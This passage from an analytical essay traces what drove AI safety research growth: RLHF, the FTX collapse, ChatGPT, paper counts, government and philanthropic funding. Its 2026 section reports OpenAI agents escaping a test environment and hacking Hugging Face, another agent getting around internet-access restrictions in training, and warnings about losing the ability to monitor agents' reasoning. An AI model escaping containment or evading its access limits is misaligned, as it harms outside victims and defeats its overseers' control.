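RLHF turned out to be a good way to fix this, and a cheap way to improve a product. Safety researchers had developed it for controlling future systems, and OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had tried it on games and simulated robots in 2017. The training now worked in much the same way, except that people compared written answers instead of video clips. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

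Krueger, an AI researcher who had spent years warning his colleagues, recalls that they finally took up alignment because its methods were useful for language models, not because they were curious or feared extinction. From about 2020, students wanted to work on alignment, but their professors told them it was a waste of time, as professors had once said about deep learning. In 2021 and 2022, some of the professors began asking him what to do about the danger, which he attributes to how capable the models had become.

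Krueger's testimony deserves some weight for the same reason as Selman's. After years of argument he could easily have credited persuasion, but he credits the technology. His account explains why other researchers wanted alignment methods, but not why a method was ready for them. Christiano, Amodei and Leike had developed RLHF before it had any commercial use, and all three had ties to the organisers. Companies would probably have found something similar without them, though perhaps a few years later, since researchers were already training simple systems from human comparisons in 2012 and the commercial reward was large.

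### FTX and ChatGPT, November 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest donors. Between February and August 2022 it made $18.7m in named grants for AI safety, or about $32m by a looser estimate. The 2026 dataset lists pledges of about $160m, but the fund supported other causes too, so AI safety did not lose the whole difference between the pledges and the grants. The grants stopped when FTX collapsed in November, and some grantees had to return money.

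OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of the same month. This looks like a natural experiment, because funding for safety fell for reasons unrelated to AI just as attention to AI soared. If grants had determined how fast research grew, growth should have slowed, but the dataset's counts from arXiv, an online archive where AI researchers post their papers, show the opposite.

| Year | Distinct AI safety papers | Growth | Interpretability papers | Papers on RLHF and related methods |
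|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% | 657 | 1,777 |

The last two columns come from separate keyword searches, so they are not parts of the total. By 2025 RLHF had become standard engineering, and many of the papers about it had little to do with safety.

If the number of safety papers had grown by 22% again in 2023, there would have been about 519. There were 371 more than that, but this isn't enough evidence to attribute the difference to ChatGPT.

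One problem is that other funders replaced FTX's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, raised its giving from $18.1m in 2022 to $42.3m in 2023, an increase larger than FTX's named grants. The British government also committed £100m to a new AI safety body in 2023. Total funding may therefore not have fallen for long, if it fell at all.

Papers also take time to publish. Researchers who got FTX money in the summer of 2022 would often have published in 2023, so the damage might have shown up only in 2024. Growth was even faster that year, which makes a delayed effect less likely, but growth due to ChatGPT could have hidden one.

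The episode counts against the view that research grows in step with grants. ChatGPT both attracted news coverage and gave researchers something to study, so we cannot tell from this episode which of the two made it matter.

ChatGPT's release can be roughly compared with AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Both were front-page news, but outsiders could not run AlphaGo, whereas anyone with a browser could try to make ChatGPT misbehave. The three conferences accepted nine safety papers three years after AlphaGo's match and hundreds three years after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that access to a capable system mattered more than headlines, although ChatGPT also stayed in the news for much longer.

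Staff numbers make it a little easier to separate the effects of attention and tractability. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the technical workforce grew from about 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while the number working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects grew from about 100 to 500. Technical organisations began to multiply around 2020, when language models became useful to study, and non-technical ones around 2023, when politicians and the public had noticed the models. This is roughly what we would expect if tractability mainly drew in technical researchers and attention mainly drew in everyone else. Some of the apparent growth comes from better counting, because the 2025 edition lists more organisations than the 2022 edition did.

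### Narrow and broad counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts far more research as AI safety, including work on fairness, gender bias, explainable AI and data poisoning (corrupting the data that a system learns from). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that yearly output grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives the increase as from around 1,800 articles to over 7,000.

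ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole grew by 121% over the same years. Safety articles grew by 315%, so their share of all AI articles rose by about 88%. The narrower counts can be adjusted in a similar way.

| Count | Years | Growth in safety research | Growth in the wider field | Growth in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, very broad definition | 2017–2022 | 4.2 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 times |
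| 2026 dataset, safety phrases on arXiv | 2021–2025 | 10.9 times | About 4 times | 2.7 times |
| Three machine learning conferences | 2019–2026 | Over 100 times | About 4 times | Over 25 times |

The 4 in the second row is approximate. It is based on an estimate, quoted by a reader in the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, that the number of machine learning papers doubles every two years. The last row starts from nine papers. If the classifier had missed six others, the increase in safety's share would fall from over 25 times to about 17.

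Roytburg and Miller found that about 2.8% of the 102,329 papers in their collection were purely about safety, a share between the broad and narrow estimates. In the three-conference count, safety's share was 4.2% over the whole period and 8.3% in 2026.

The timing of growth also depends on how safety research is defined. Under the broad definition, it had already quadrupled by 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain most of that increase. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* does describe an especially big jump in 2023. The narrow arXiv count grew by only 22% in 2022, while machine learning as a whole was doubling every two years, or growing by about 41% a year. The narrow count then grew much faster in 2023.

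ETO's figures by country indicate that the organisers deserve little credit for the broad growth. From 2019 to 2024, the number of safety articles with American authors grew by 66%, compared with 119% for Britain, 365% for China and 1,481% for India. Open Philanthropy, MIRI and most of the field's other early institutions were American, so if they had been driving this kind of research, American growth should have been among the fastest. The ten companies with the most articles included Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

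All of these counts have weaknesses. ETO trained a model to recognise safety articles and warns that it makes mistakes. The arXiv count relies on phrases in titles and abstracts, so relabelled work would inflate it. The dataset's list of 323 events is an even less reliable measure of activity, because its compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. The list records 24 new organisations in 2024 and seven in 2025, and we can't tell how much of that drop is real.

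### Who wrote the papers

The conference count includes a more direct test of coordination. The researchers searched the author affiliations and acknowledgements in each safety paper for links to any safety organisation, training programme or funder on a list.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a link | 5 | 150 |
| Papers without one | 4 | 804 |
| Share with a link | 56% | 16% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, even though nine papers is a tiny sample. If each of the nine 2019 papers had a 16% chance of a link, the probability that five or more would have one is below 1%. Papers with a link account for only about 15% of the growth between the two years.

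The search misses some connections, such as when authors thank a mentor only in an appendix. The researchers estimate that they missed around a tenth of the affiliations, and adding those would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

Staff numbers also support this. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers on arXiv grew almost ninefold, while the technical staff of dedicated safety organisations doubled. Either staff at these organisations became more than four times as productive, or most of the extra papers came from people elsewhere.

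By the 2020s most of the growth came from outside the organisers' institutions, though the organisers may still have influenced it indirectly. For example, a student in Singapore with no ties to any safety group might have chosen her subject after reading a paper that Open Philanthropy funded, and the search would count her as an outsider. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the papers, and the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in ten.

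The topics researchers chose fit the tractability explanation best. Nearly half of the 2,328 conference papers were about interpretability or alignment training, which researchers can do on models they already have. Only nine were about AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and 27 were about agent foundations, the mathematical work that MIRI pioneered. But safety researchers often publish this work on blogs, so the conference counts understate how much of it there is.

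### Governments, donors and closures

Governments had given AI safety very little money before ChatGPT. The 2026 dataset shows public funding overtaking philanthropy around 2023, mostly because of British spending. It lists about $159m for the British AI Safety Institute and related programmes, $74m for another British research agency, $36.5m for Canada and $19.7m for Australia.

Much of that lead depends on when the money is counted. Canada's $36.5m covers five years, or about $7m a year, and several other entries are announced budgets rather than money spent. Over the whole period to June 2026, philanthropic grants total about $415m and government programmes about $339m.

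Public attention probably came first here, since the British and American institutes date from 2023. But governments could hire and consult people the field had already trained. The non-profit METR, which began in 2022 as ARC Evals, was testing models for dangerous abilities before any government had an institute to do so. Both government institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the British one now concentrates more on security.

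Grants and papers do not match well by subject either. The dataset lists only $1.04m in grants specifically for interpretability, but 657 papers on the subject in 2025 alone. By the dataset's calculation, that was about 37 times as much research as expected from the grants. But companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind paid for much of the best-known work, and grant records leave out what a company spends on its own staff. The interpretability total would also exclude grants for a group's general budget and the $50m that the start-up Goodfire raised from investors.

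Open Philanthropy's awards fell after 2021, to about $46m in 2023 and between $28m and $50m in 2024, depending on the method of counting. Yet the number of papers grew fivefold between 2022 and 2024. This growth would have been surprising if the field had still depended on Open Philanthropy as heavily as it did in 2016, when money from FLI and Open Philanthropy made up so much of the total funding.

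The older institutions were also closing or shrinking. FHI closed in April 2024, and MIRI gave up most of its technical research the same year. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. These closures and cutbacks hurt particular lines of work, but none produced a visible dip in the yearly totals.

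### Donors made rich by AI

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed up to $160m to Resolution, a month-old non-profit. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution is guaranteed $108m and can get the other $52m if it hires well and needs the computing power. The guaranteed amount is almost five times the $22m or so that, by Farquhar's estimates, the whole field spent from 2014 to 2017.

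Resolution plans to use AI systems to help produce alignment theory. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that leading models can now make real theoretical progress, and that theory offers more reliable ways to check an answer than trying to improve a score in experiments. If that is right, AI progress has made even the mathematical side of the field more tractable. For example, a model might try hundreds of approaches to one of MIRI's old problems and leave people to check the proofs.

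The grant is weak evidence that the plan will work. Resolution was recruiting when it made the argument, and it cited growing funding as another reason to be ambitious. Coefficient made its final decision six weeks after the first conversation, so it can't have waited for results. As with Karnofsky's decision in 2016, a funder is betting that a problem is tractable partly because people who want to work on it say so. A theorem from this work that changes how a company trains its models would be better evidence.

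Much of the new money depends on the success of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects wealth from AI to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5tn. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112bn. Many employees, though, cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In Spear's *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, a philanthropy consultant said he had not yet seen hard evidence of billions being committed. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than to global health or animals.

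The field does depend on funders with ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Coefficient distributes, was an early investor in the company, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But the Center for AI Safety, which is campaigning against Anthropic's recent conduct, overstates this dependence in its newsletter *AISN #86*, which claims that the company's leaders built most of the field and are roughly its only funder. Governments alone have committed hundreds of millions of dollars.

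The causes are harder to separate than they were in 2015 because when AI improves, AI companies become more valuable, their shareholders have more to give, and safety grants rise. If grants and AI progress increase together in the late 2020s, the correlation will not show whether the grants had any effect of their own.

A crash in AI shares would help test whether safety research depends on grants. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), a contributor reports that Anthropic's model Claude estimated a 10% chance that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years, and says they would have guessed higher. Donors would then have much less to give, but researchers would still have the models. If safety papers kept appearing, that would be better evidence against the need for grants than the FTX collapse was, provided that interest in AI survived the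 crash.

Private investment also makes safety spending hard to measure. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in 2024, has raised $8bn, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026). That is more than ten times the total of all the grants in the 2026 dataset. The company wants to build superintelligence as well as make it safe, so counting all of its money as safety spending would repeat the problem with the 2017 OpenAI grant on a much larger scale. Some company money is easier to classify. For example, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5m for outside researchers through The Alignment Project.

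### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the kind of failure safety researchers had long warned about, and it had real victims, so the reaction is a test of what prompts companies to act.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate. Redwood had a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving, so donors had already paid for some of the expertise that OpenAI needed. An organiser could fairly say that field-building exists for such cases, because nobody could have trained those investigators in the weeks after the attack.

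Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and that OpenAI said it would pause other training and most tool use for its most capable models.

These pauses are stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities than its first few safety hires were, because stopping training delays products and lets rivals catch up. They still do not show why OpenAI stopped, since a company whose agents have hacked a stranger's computers has good reason to worry about lawsuits and regulators even if its managers care little about existential risk. The Center for AI Safety reports that in November four campaign groups sued OpenAI and four other AI companies.

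OpenAI's safety staff changed a great deal in the same months, but not all of the changes were a response to the attack. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported on 11 July that OpenAI was merging safety with research and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. According to OpenAI, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and the company did not connect it with its own agents until the 20th, so the merger must have had another cause.

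The Financial Times then reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes this as part of a wider restructuring. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the specialists in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to the new head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The two sides may be describing the same arrangement, since the Financial Times also said that senior staff had moved to teams covering particular risks. Anyone measuring companies' commitment to safety by counting their safety teams would have to decide whether to include this one.

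In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its main technical contact with METR. He says managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI cites a "significant breach of trust" and denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). The three published a letter, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered with a memo to staff and a public statement.

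An outsider can't say who is right without the evidence behind the accusation. Even by OpenAI's account, three people who knew the incident well lost their jobs within months of it. So a visible failure does not guarantee that the safety staff closest to it will gain influence, or even stay.

The public reacted more strongly. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned about the danger, and the pollster David Shor found that voters' attention to AI had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. thezvi reports Shor's finding in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* and notes that AI still ranked only 22nd among 39 issues. Members of Congress who had been hard to reach began asking for meetings with people from the field. It is too early to say whether any of this will increase safety research, because a student who switched to the field in September would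 have published little by December.

### What later growth can show about 2014 to 2017

The commercial value of RLHF cannot explain the early growth, because researchers published the main experiment only in June 2017. Companies did not need RLHF for language models until years later, and ChatGPT came later still. Useful products and public access to AI seem to have driven much of the growth in the 2020s, but something else must have started the field. The organisers may therefore have mattered more in the earlier period. This is consistent with the fact that people with links to them produced more than half of the few safety papers at the 2019 conferences.

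The FTX collapse and the closure of FHI do not show what would have happened in 2015 without organisers, because a grant programme can matter a great deal to a field of a dozen people and hardly at all to one of several hundred. FLI's 2015 grants may have paid for a large part of the whole field's research in the following year. By 2022 a student could find supervisors, jobs, published methods and models to experiment on, and the loss of a donor did not remove any of these.

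It would be the reverse mistake to credit the organisers with everything that came after them. The work of 2014 to 2017 might have had a large influence on the 804 conference papers of 2026 without a link to any safety group, or almost none. Researchers could check this by tracing the citations in a sample of those papers. If most of them lead back to *Concrete Problems* and the human preferences experiment, the early network shaped work it no longer funds. If they lead mainly to research on adversarial examples, language processing and computer security, the later field would probably have looked much the same without the early network.

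Citations would still not show how long alignment research would have been delayed without the earlier papers, workshops and grants. Krueger remembers professors discouraging students from working on alignment until language models made it useful. Without the earlier work, those students might have begun in 2023 with no methods to build on, or a company might have invented RLHF for its own purposes in 2021 under another name.
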